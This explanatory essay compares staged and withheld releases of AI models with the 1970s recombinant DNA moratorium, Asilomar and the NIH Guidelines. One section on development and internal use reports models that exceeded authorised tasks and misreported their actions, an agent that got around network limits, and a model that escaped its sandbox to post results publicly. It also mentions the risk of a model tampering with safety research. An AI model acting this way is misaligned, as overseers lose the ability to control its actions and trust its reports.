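# Staged and withheld release of powerful AI models, and the precedent of recombinant DNA research

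## What does it mean to stage or withhold the release of an AI model?

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program trained on a large body of text to continue the text it is given), but published only the smallest of its four versions. It released the larger ones over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) attributes the delay to fears of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. In April 2026 a rival company, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's account, only the best human experts could match the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to chosen organisations, most of which build or maintain important software, but not to the public (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

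Neither company could tell in advance how much harm its model would do if other people used it. Developers in that position can hold back part or all of a model in several ways. The debate over whether they should has drawn on a precedent from 1974, when a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms in the laboratory. They asked for the pause because nobody knew how dangerous the products might be.

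### What a developer can hand over

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model or alter it by training it further. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can instead keep the weights on its own computers and let users send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), an arrangement called API access. The developer can then see what users ask for, refuse some requests and close accounts.

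Staged release means releasing a model in steps, with a review between them. The review distinguishes it from an ordinary product schedule. The steps can be increasing model sizes, as with GPT-2, whose versions ran from 124 million to about 1.5 billion weights. They can also be larger groups of users. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access to Mythos Preview for about 150 more organisations, two months after roughly fifty had received it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes the time between steps as a period for watching what malicious users do and studying possible harms. She estimates that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

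Restricted access, often called "trusted access", means giving a model only to approved users. Withheld release means announcing a model, or using it inside the company, without making it available to the public. The categories overlap. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public while giving its partners restricted access, and as the number of partners grew, the arrangement came to resemble a staged release too.

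A developer can also release a model to the public but limit some of its abilities to selected users. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards (training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests) that blocked work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which had the relevant safeguards lifted.

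### From fully closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman led the work on OpenAI's GPT-2 report and later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She arranged the release options along what she calls a gradient, with six levels based on systems that developers disclosed between 2018 and 2022.

| Level of access | What people outside the company get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
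| Gradual or staged | Successive versions or wider access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes with further training at arm's length | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component (the training data may be missing) | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, including weights, code and training data | BigScience's BLOOM |

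Outsiders can audit a system and build on it more easily when its release is more open, but the developer can do less about misuse. A more closed release gives the developer more control, but it leaves a few wealthy companies to decide who benefits and whose research goes ahead.

A staged release moves a model along the scale over time, so it doesn't fit neatly at one point. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 began as a staged release and would now count as downloadable. Developers also choose separately whether to open a hosted model, an API or a download to everyone or only to approved users. Restricting a download to approved users is a weak barrier, since an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague and the developer may never find out.

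In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gives a reason to treat the step from API access to download as the large one. He argues that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A download gives users both, while API access lets them use the tool without getting the information needed to rebuild it. His term "structured access" covers arrangements that combine two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction keep users from removing the use controls or making a copy without them. His early example is GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. The company sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case.

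Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same result by publishing some pieces of a model and withholding others. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the final piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the model for any purpose, so withholding the code didn't limit people to harmless uses.

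He puts GPT-2 in the same class and calls it "selective disclosure". The smaller versions were weaker at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. On this analysis, OpenAI could not reverse any of its four steps in 2019, whereas in 2026 Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview and sold its partners access to the model.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that run it, which also have a commercial interest in selling access. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He adds that wide availability may mostly benefit people who already have power. For example, employees cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss. These points weaken the case for equating openness with democracy, but they do not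 make companies accountable for their own choices. Shevlane himself looks to governments or independent bodies to set the rules.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Choosing a level of access is hard mainly because a developer usually does not know what a model will do in the world. Withholding a model by mistake is easier to correct than releasing it by mistake, because the developer can still publish the weights later but cannot recall them once they are published, whatever it learns afterwards.

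A developer can withdraw or restrict hosted access to a model, but not once the model is on thousands of private computers. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman, somebody leaked them after twelve days, which ended the staged release. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, because a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 later returned for a small group of defenders. Even so, withdrawing API access undoes only part of a release. Users keep whatever they have already made with the model, and some may have used its outputs to train an imitation, which Shevlane discusses as "model stealing".

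Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits. Within months of GPT-2's first release, people were using it to complete computer code and correct grammar. Delay does more harm with a model like Mythos Preview, because its ability to find flaws helps people who want to repair them as well as those who want to break in. A hospital or small software firm that is not among the partners with access goes without a tool that could have protected it.

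By delaying a release, a developer can gain information and perhaps give others time to prepare. The delay is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it and nobody else releases an equivalent model in the meantime. The first condition is hard to meet. A trial among vetted security teams can show how well a model finds security flaws and whether it misbehaves, but it offers little evidence of what criminals would do with the model, because vetting is meant to exclude them.

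Much of the disagreement about release concerns such conditions. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) suggests that people who seem to hold opposed values often disagree about facts. They may disagree about whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater danger, whether restriction works when a rival can build the same thing, or how soon far more dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects such models soon has a reason to practise caution now, even on a model that turns out to be harmless, while someone who thinks they are distant will see little but the drawbacks. Expecting dangerous models soon allows a person to defend a restriction without claiming that the model in question is dangerous, which makes the defence hard to refute with evidence about that model.

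### Development, release and internal use

A developer can stop building a model, keep it from the public, or limit its own use of the model. These decisions are easy to confuse, but a developer can make any one of them without the other two.

OpenAI took all three steps in the summer and autumn of 2026, in separate cases. It halted some development in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for deployment, and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. In September OpenAI withheld the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks in internal tests and had not always disclosed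 accurately what it had done. The company also stopped training its most capable models that month, after an agent in a training run got around its network limits. That agent was a different model from Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

A company can also restrict a model at an earlier stage, when only internal use is at issue. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that a limited number of people inside the company were using. The model was instructed to post some results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (an enclosed computing environment) and posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests and monitoring from the failures it had seen, and then restored limited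 use.

A company may use a model widely while withholding it from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company made an early version available to its own staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour internal review that it had never before required. A passage from the same document, reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, adds that Anthropic came to use the model "quite broadly" and often with less human involvement than earlier models.

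Withholding a release guards against malicious or careless outsiders, but not against a model that acts against its developer's wishes inside the company. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered how a model with wide permissions inside an organisation might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The company has since acknowledged to Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, as reported in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, before staff may use models such as GPT-6 Astra.

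### How one company's decision becomes a norm

A release norm is a shared expectation among developers about when and how to make a model available. One company's choice becomes a norm when other developers expect it, follow it and criticise those who do not. Acting alike is not enough, because companies may do the same thing for unrelated reasons.

In 2019, the norm among AI researchers already favoured openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that put its articles behind a paywall, and the growing demand from leading conferences that authors publish code and data. OpenAI therefore broke with expectations when it held GPT-2 back, and it drew criticism for doing so. The researcher Zachary Lipton, for example, suggested that the decision was either futile or a way of creating hype.

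Some others followed OpenAI's example. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues mention the makers of Grover, a similar model, who also released it in increments, and a student in Munich who reproduced GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers. Another group of students published their copy, partly to show that it was feasible. In her later survey, Solaiman found that closed or limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially at large companies. That trend is weak evidence of a norm, since a company that keeps its weights private can also charge for every request. Solaiman also found no standards body that could say what responsible release required.

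The signs from 2026 are somewhat stronger. Anthropic said its safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so the decision was voluntary, and it invited other companies to help set industry standards. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of businesses first, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted the resemblance to Anthropic's restricted release. Outside the companies, the software developer Simon Willison called the restriction on Mythos Preview a reasonable trade-off, though he was not among the trusted partners. There is no comparable agreement on development. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly at odds, with OpenAI slowing its training and Anthropic maintaining that adequate safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

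In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The release outwardly resembled that of Mythos Preview two months earlier, when a few approved users also received access to a powerful model. But because OpenAI acted at the government's request and objected to the process, its decision is weak evidence of what developers expect of one another.

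## What did recombinant DNA researchers hold back in the 1970s, and how?

Between 1971 and 1976, molecular biologists postponed some experiments and set conditions on others, but neither their agreements nor the rules that followed restricted publication. The process began with a student's project on a tumour virus and expanded from one laboratory's private decision to rules for the whole field.

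### The experiment that Berg's laboratory dropped

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some newborn laboratory animals. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, began preparing to put SV40 genes into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She planned to join the viral DNA to a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Bacteria that took up the joined molecule would then copy the virus's genes as they multiplied. Mertz hoped to return the copies to mammalian cells to learn what each gene did and how the virus causes tumours.

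In June 1971 she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might carry a cancer-causing gene out of the laboratory and into people's guts, so he rang Berg and told him to stop. Pollack and a colleague also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about such dangers but never sent it, according to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022).

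Berg did not agree at first. He later told Discover magazine that the call had annoyed him and that he had told the caller to go to hell. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he knew that countless laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and that the virus had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine without apparent harm. But nobody had yet put its genes into a gut bacterium. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a lecture Berg gave on his work that same summer at a school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued until midnight over the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. After talking to colleagues, he decided that he could not be certain the experiment was safe.

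His laboratory still built a molecule that joined SV40 DNA to bacterial genes, and published the method in 1972. It did not take the next step of putting the molecule into bacteria. Mertz gave up her project, partly because she also doubted whether anyone should develop genetic engineering.

### From a private decision to a public request

Two years later, many more laboratories could do this kind of work. At a conference on nucleic acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described methods that made it far easier to join DNA from any two organisms, according to the case study *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). A majority of those present voted to tell the US National Academy of Sciences of their concern. In the resulting letter, the conference's two chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory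 workers and the public. They asked the Academy to set up a study committee but did not ask anyone to stop work.

That summer John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Boyer and the Stanford geneticist Stanley N. Cohen to put toad DNA into *E. coli*, which copied it. Yi argues that this experiment was crucial in changing opinion about the technique. It heightened fears that dangerous genes might cross between species and escape from the laboratory. It also encouraged commercial ambitions, because it suggested that bacteria could make drugs and other valuable chemicals.

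The Academy's committee, with Berg as chairman, replied in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its eleven signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** covered new plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains did not already have it. It also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
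- **Type 2** covered joining all or part of the DNA of a cancer-causing virus, or any other animal virus, to DNA that replicates on its own, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

Mertz's project belonged to Type 2. The signatories were more lenient about experiments like Morrow's, which joined ordinary animal DNA to a plasmid or to the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. They asked only that researchers weigh such plans carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. Grace counts three types of experiment that the moratorium delayed, but the signatories asked researchers to defer only Types 1 and 2. The letter's requests did not cover a good deal of other recombinant DNA work, such as joining harmless DNA from one bacterium to a plasmid from another.

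The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds most biomedical research, to appoint advisers who would oversee studies of the hazards and write guidelines. It proposed an international meeting early the following year. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. They wanted the pause to last until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

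### Asilomar: containment to match the risk

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, including 21 journalists, in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The organisers limited attendance and invited mainly people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, along with experts on its hazards. They drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day. In the final session, the participants debated each part, proposed amendments and voted by show of hands.

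An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research should go ahead under suitable containment, meaning barriers that keep an experiment's products from escaping. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) stated the central rule in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*: "the effectiveness of the containment should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". Researchers would rank experiments by danger and precautions by strength, then use the stronger precautions for the more dangerous experiments.

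The barriers were physical and biological. Physical containment included laboratory practice, equipment and the building. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria, and on plasmids or viruses that could not easily spread to other hosts, so that an escaped organism would probably die. The organisers expected biological containment to limit spread more than physical containment would. They warned researchers to test weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them.

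The statement set out four levels of risk: minimal, low, moderate and high. At the minimal level, researchers wore laboratory coats, did not eat or smoke at the bench, and disinfected contaminated materials promptly. At the high level, they worked behind air locks, changed clothes on entry, showered on leaving, and used only weakened organisms that had passed rigorous tests. The low level covered experiments that produced new kinds of organisms not expected to be more harmful, and the moderate level covered those that might well produce a dangerous organism.

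Participants agreed to keep deferring experiments that seemed too dangerous for any available containment. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of organisms that could make harmful products.

Researchers had learned little about the hazards during the seven-month moratorium on most of the deferred work. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, acknowledges that the participants had few data for a scientifically defensible judgement. The organisers wrote at the time that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. They added that molecular biologists did not usually do the experiments needed to answer these questions.

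The pause therefore ended mainly because the second of the two conditions, preventing spread, seemed achievable, although the weakened strains were still in development. Participants agreed to share improved strains freely with any interested researcher. They also chose to start with strict precautions and revise them as evidence came in, although the organisers recognised that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

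### The NIH Guidelines and their two scales

The Asilomar organisers urged individual scientists to follow the conference's recommendations until national bodies had written their own rules. In the United States, writing them was the job of an advisory committee that the NIH had set up in October 1974 in response to the Berg letter.

The committee debated three versions and settled on a text in December 1975 by voting item by item. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, describes this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He then insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented, and issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) said in its announcement that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions than the Guidelines.

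The Guidelines prohibited six classes of experiment for the time being. Singer (1977), one of the two chairs who had written to the Academy in 1973, lists them in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Researchers were not to use DNA from dangerous pathogens, such as the smallpox virus, or from certain tumour viruses. They were not to clone genes for highly potent toxins, make plant diseases more severe or widespread, or give microbes a drug resistance that could undermine treatment. They were also not to release any recombinant organism into the environment, or to grow ten litres or more of organisms known to make harmful products, though the committee could make exceptions to the volume limit.

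The Guidelines required each permitted experiment with *E. coli* to meet a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3, so that one barrier would remain if the other failed.

| Level | What it meant |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice by trained staff |
| P2 and P3 | Increasingly strict special procedures and facilities, including safety cabinets and rooms at lower air pressure than the rest of the building |
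| P4 | An isolated facility with the strongest available containment |
| EK1 | The common laboratory strain *E. coli* K12 with existing plasmids or viruses, which rarely spread by themselves |
| EK2 | A genetically weakened bacterium, plasmid or virus, with laboratory tests showing very low survival outside special conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments |

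The required levels depended mainly on the source of the foreign DNA. Researchers who inserted a random mixture of an organism's DNA fragments generally needed P2 and EK1 if the DNA came from plants, and P3 and EK2 if it came from birds. Primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, because its genes might work in humans and the tissue might carry dangerous viruses.

Researchers could qualify for lighter precautions by learning more about their material. For example, if they purified a fragment of bird DNA to 99 per cent and showed that it contained no harmful genes, they could go down one step on either scale.

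The status of putting SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, as Mertz had planned to do, changed at each stage. The 1974 letter placed it among the deferred experiments. At Asilomar, participants agreed to allow such work at moderate-risk containment if the bacteria and plasmids had a demonstrably limited ability to grow outside the laboratory. The 1976 Guidelines also allowed it, because their ban covered moderate-risk tumour viruses and the National Cancer Institute classed SV40 as low-risk. But they now required either P4 containment with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

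In practice only the first option was open. Singer reports that as of January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval and few P4 facilities existed, so most laboratories could not do the experiment even though it was permitted. A researcher who cloned the viral DNA and showed that it was free of harmful regions could continue at P3 and EK2. NIH had by then approved a few EK2 systems, most of them based on a weakened *E. coli* strain, χ1776. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their makers had believed, so this barrier was less secure than the levels implied.

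### Why researchers complied

Berg describes the moratorium as "universally observed", and Grace agrees. The 1974 letter did not provide for inspections, so they are probably relying on the absence of known breaches. Even so, such wide compliance is striking, because the request had no legal force and was made to scientists in many countries who were eager to use a new technique.

One reason was the standing of the signatories. Grace quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who thought the list of names read like a "Who's Who in molecular biology". Several signatories also had something to lose, because the pause they were asking colleagues to join applied to their own laboratories. The letter cited unpublished experiments by three of them, Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness.

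The field was also small and young. Many of the people doing or planning such experiments could meet in one conference centre, and they depended on one another for materials, jobs and reputation. A scientist who broke the moratorium would normally have wanted to publish the result, and doing so would have exposed the breach. This advantage was already shrinking because the methods Boyer described in 1973 had made the work easy enough for newcomers, including scientists from other fields with little training in handling microbes.

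It also helped that the signatories left much of the field free to continue and proposed a meeting within months to reconsider the rest. Fredrickson's account gives some reason to doubt that researchers would have voluntarily kept to a longer or wider moratorium. By the spring of 1976, he writes, the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists".

From June 1976, the threat of losing funding helped enforce the restrictions, as concern for reputation had before. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH was the main funder of this research and required every researcher it supported to follow the Guidelines. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards, describe their containment and certify that they had suitable facilities. Their institutions had to set up biohazard committees, and the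 NIH panels that judged the science also reviewed the safety plans.

Other US agencies soon adopted the same rules, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense. The Guidelines were not law, but as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained, an agency could enforce them on anyone who received federal funds. They did not bind privately funded researchers, though Grace finds that companies widely followed them anyway. The breach that Yi mentions occurred at a university, when UCSF scientists broke the rules in a later race to clone the insulin gene.

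Scientists also feared that others would write stricter rules if they did not write their own. Berg recalls that the participants at Asilomar had a stake in moving the science forward and in "not leaving the rules for conducting the research to be set by others". Grace reports substantial concern at the time about government regulation. The threat was vague in 1975 but became more definite in 1976, when Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other places held hearings on local controls.

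Congress seems to have mattered less at this stage. The first of that Congress's twelve bills to regulate the research did not appear until February 1977. That month leading scientists came to NIH, at its invitation, to read passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. By Fredrickson's account, some of their indifference remained until an acrimonious forum at the National Academy of Sciences two weeks later. Fear of outside control in general, and later of a patchwork of local rules, therefore explains why researchers complied from 1974 to 1976 better than fear of any particular federal law.

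### The dissenters

Grace reports that three prominent scientists, James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley N. Cohen, voted against the organisers' document at the end of the Asilomar meeting. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) counts only two dissenters, Watson and Lederberg. Both were Nobel laureates. Grace calls Cohen a laureate too, but she has confused him with a biochemist of the same name.

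Watson and Cohen had both signed the 1974 letter in support of a short pause, but they voted against the rules that replaced it. Watson and Lederberg objected that nobody could quantify the risks in advance, and that regulating them might bring the police into the laboratory.

The organisers largely accepted the first part of this objection, writing that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Fredrickson's remark about parliamentary procedure suggests that the process had not become much more exact by the end of the year. After issuing the Guidelines, NIH similarly acknowledged in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) that confidence in them rested essentially on the judgement of scientists.

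The two sides disagreed about how to act on that ignorance. The organisers wanted to begin with strict precautions and relax them later. The dissenters doubted that rules based on guesswork would stay in scientists' hands or be easy to remove. The penalties in the bills of 1977 gave some grounds for their worry about the police, but Congress never passed a law restricting the research.

The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that recombinant organisms posed no risk to the public because natural selection would work against them outside the laboratory. Some scientists and officials, however, were certain that lifting the moratorium was a blunder. The near-unanimous vote at Asilomar was among people the organisers had invited, and opinion varied more widely outside.

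### What the meeting left out

The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. One of the five subject areas covered ethical and legal concerns, but only those arising from the research itself. A working group nevertheless added a warning about military applications and recommended an international treaty to ban them.

Berg defends the narrow agenda on practical grounds. The meeting was short, and its participants had to decide whether experiments already in preparation might endanger people's health. He writes that human genetic engineering and the other possibilities were "still far in the future", and that the organisers expected others to deal with them as they came closer. His answer is reasonable for changes to human genes, which no one could yet make. But Mertz's doubts in 1971 show that some researchers already connected the laboratory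 work with its social consequences.

The defence is harder to apply to commercial use. The Asilomar statement mentioned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later, but it offered little guidance beyond the ten-litre limit for potentially harmful products. Krimsky complained that the participants had concentrated on experiments they wanted to do themselves and taken no account of commercial ventures.

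Stanford had already filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium and three months before the meeting. Yi reports that Berg knew of the effort. The university argued that a patent would help it control how people used the technology and keep it safe, but Yi finds little evidence of effective control in the commercial races that followed. Boyer's efforts to commercialise the work led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. NIH issued guidelines that year, but private companies had no legal duty to follow them.

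## When the feared hazards did not appear, which scientific restrictions ended?

NIH relaxed its Guidelines, as the participants at Asilomar had expected, and by the summer of 1981 it had exempted most recombinant DNA research in the United States. As of October 2026, the Guidelines are still in force, although NIH has published a draft that would replace them with broader rules.

### Thirty months without a revision

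Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, judged that the Guidelines needed revision within six months of their appearance in June 1976. He thought the molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from infection experts, who better understood how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K12, the common laboratory strain, could become an epidemic pathogen. He also thought the prohibitions and the containment levels for viral DNA had needed more thought. Yet the first revised version did not take effect until 2 January 1979.

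Much of the delay was procedural. NIH had promised frequent revisions without setting a procedure for them, and nobody had the authority to make even minor changes. Its advisory committee began a new draft in January 1977 and published it in September. At a hearing that December, critics challenged some of the containment levels, so NIH called further meetings of experts on viruses and plant diseases. A second draft followed in July 1978. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that NIH mailed it to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses.

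In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Opponents filed a separate suit to block an NIH experiment meant to measure one of the feared hazards, and the government won that case in March 1978. Fredrickson observes that opponents had come to focus more on "due process" for changing and administering the rules than on what the rules covered.

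As the official responsible, he had reason to blame procedure. But he also faults NIH for issuing the Guidelines without a way to revise them, and the scientists for refusing at first to let their own institutions oversee them. The scientists had preferred to deal with a central office at NIH, and then had to wait for its approval whenever they changed a project.

### How the rules loosened

The December 1978 revision lowered the required containment for most kinds of experiment and exempted those that NIH judged least hazardous. It also set out how to change the rules. Anyone could propose an amendment, which NIH would publish at least 30 days before the advisory committee met. The committee would debate it in public and vote, and the NIH director would then decide. Fredrickson notes that these provisions even allowed for the Guidelines' "eventual elimination when the need passes". NIH amended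 the rules about every three months between that revision and 1982, by Talbot's reckoning.

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, traces the larger steps.

| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general, some experiments exempt, a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some experiments with K12; many researchers using the strain now notified only their local biosafety committee, not NIH |
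| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for experiments with additional host cells, and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Research with K12 and a few other hosts exempt |
| April 1982 | Rules still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review for certain experiments |

About 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies used the K12 strain, according to Johnson. The change of January 1980 eased containment for only some K12 experiments, and so for fewer than 80 per cent of studies. NIH went much further in July 1981, when it exempted up to 80 per cent of studies, if K12's share was about the same that year. Neither Johnson nor Talbot gives a figure for the other revisions.

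David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, and the biologist Allan Campbell wanted to go further. In April 1981 the advisory committee considered their proposal to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code, with lower containment for most experiments and no penalties for ignoring it. The proposal kept the list of prohibited experiments. A working group rejected the voluntary code, but in December the committee published a modified version of the proposal that replaced the prohibitions with warnings against cloning toxin genes and certain genes for drug resistance.

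Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, offered an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. In February 1982 the committee chose her version by 17 votes to 3, and NIH adopted it in April. A founder of the original restrictions had argued for making them optional, but the committee, though willing to exempt most of the work, wanted to keep its authority over the rest.

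Some work that the 1976 Guidelines had banned moved to case-by-case approval. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* describes the rules in 2026. Researchers who want to clone genes for highly potent toxins, or to give microbes a drug resistance that could undermine treatment, need permission from both NIH and their local committee. Experiments with more than ten litres of culture need only the local committee's approval. When companies began making human insulin, growth hormone and interferon in bacteria, they voluntarily asked NIH for permission to exceed the ten-litre limit. Talbot reports that NIH agreed after its advisory committee had studied the proposals.

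Cloning DNA in K12 is now exempt unless the DNA comes from the two most dangerous groups of pathogens. SV40 belongs to neither group, so the experiment that Janet Mertz gave up in the early 1970s would be exempt today.

### What the loosening rested on

The first large relaxation of the NIH Guidelines depended mainly on expert judgement. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review old and new information about laboratory bacteria. According to Talbot, they reached a consensus that the E. coli strain K12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. NIH did not publish a plan for risk experiments until 1979, after the revised Guidelines had taken effect.

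The best-known experiment on the hazards was the one the lawsuit had tried to block. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, chose polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40 that can cause tumours in newborn rodents. A very small dose infects a mouse, and the infection is easy to detect. With colleagues, they put the viral DNA into weakened *E. coli* under the strictest containment, then gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. If bacteria could carry a tumour virus into an animal, as Robert Pollack had feared when he rang Berg in 1971, some of the mice should have been infected.

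None of the mice given live bacteria carrying the viral DNA became infected, according to results the team published in 1979. When the researchers purified the joined DNA and injected it without the bacteria, some forms of it did infect mice, though much less readily than the virus itself. Supporters of the research concluded that the viral DNA was safer inside a bacterium than in the virus it came from. Critics pointed out that viral DNA could still be infectious after bacteria had copied it. Both interpretations fit the data, but only the first concerned the accident people had feared most, the escape of live bacteria.

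The polyoma results came too late to support the 1978 revision but before the changes of 1980 and 1981. They covered one virus, one species of bacterium and a few ways of exposing an animal. They could not show how other viruses would behave and had no bearing on different fears, such as bacteria making a toxin or a hormone in someone's gut.

Tests of the weakened strains checked whether an escaped organism would survive. Researchers had made these bacteria dependent on nutrients scarce in nature, and sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids in the gut. The tests could cover only the conditions that someone had thought to try. The strains proved hardier than expected, but this weakened the case for loosening the restrictions less than it might have. The 1981 exemption also covered ordinary K12, and survival mattered less if the strain was harmless.

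Another argument came from experience. By 1983 researchers had been doing recombinant DNA experiments for over ten years and had made millions of clones in thousands of laboratories. Talbot, of NIH, reported that "no actual hazard has been demonstrated".

A clean record of that length rules out frequent accidents, but it is weaker evidence against rare ones. If *n* independent trials produce no harm, the chance of harm in each trial is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. One million harmless clones would therefore put the risk below about three in a million for each clone. That limit would still allow several accidents as laboratories made millions more clones, and a single accident could start an epidemic. The calculation also assumes that all the clones carried the same risk and that somebody would have noticed any harm. A slight rise in cancer decades later could easily have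 escaped notice.

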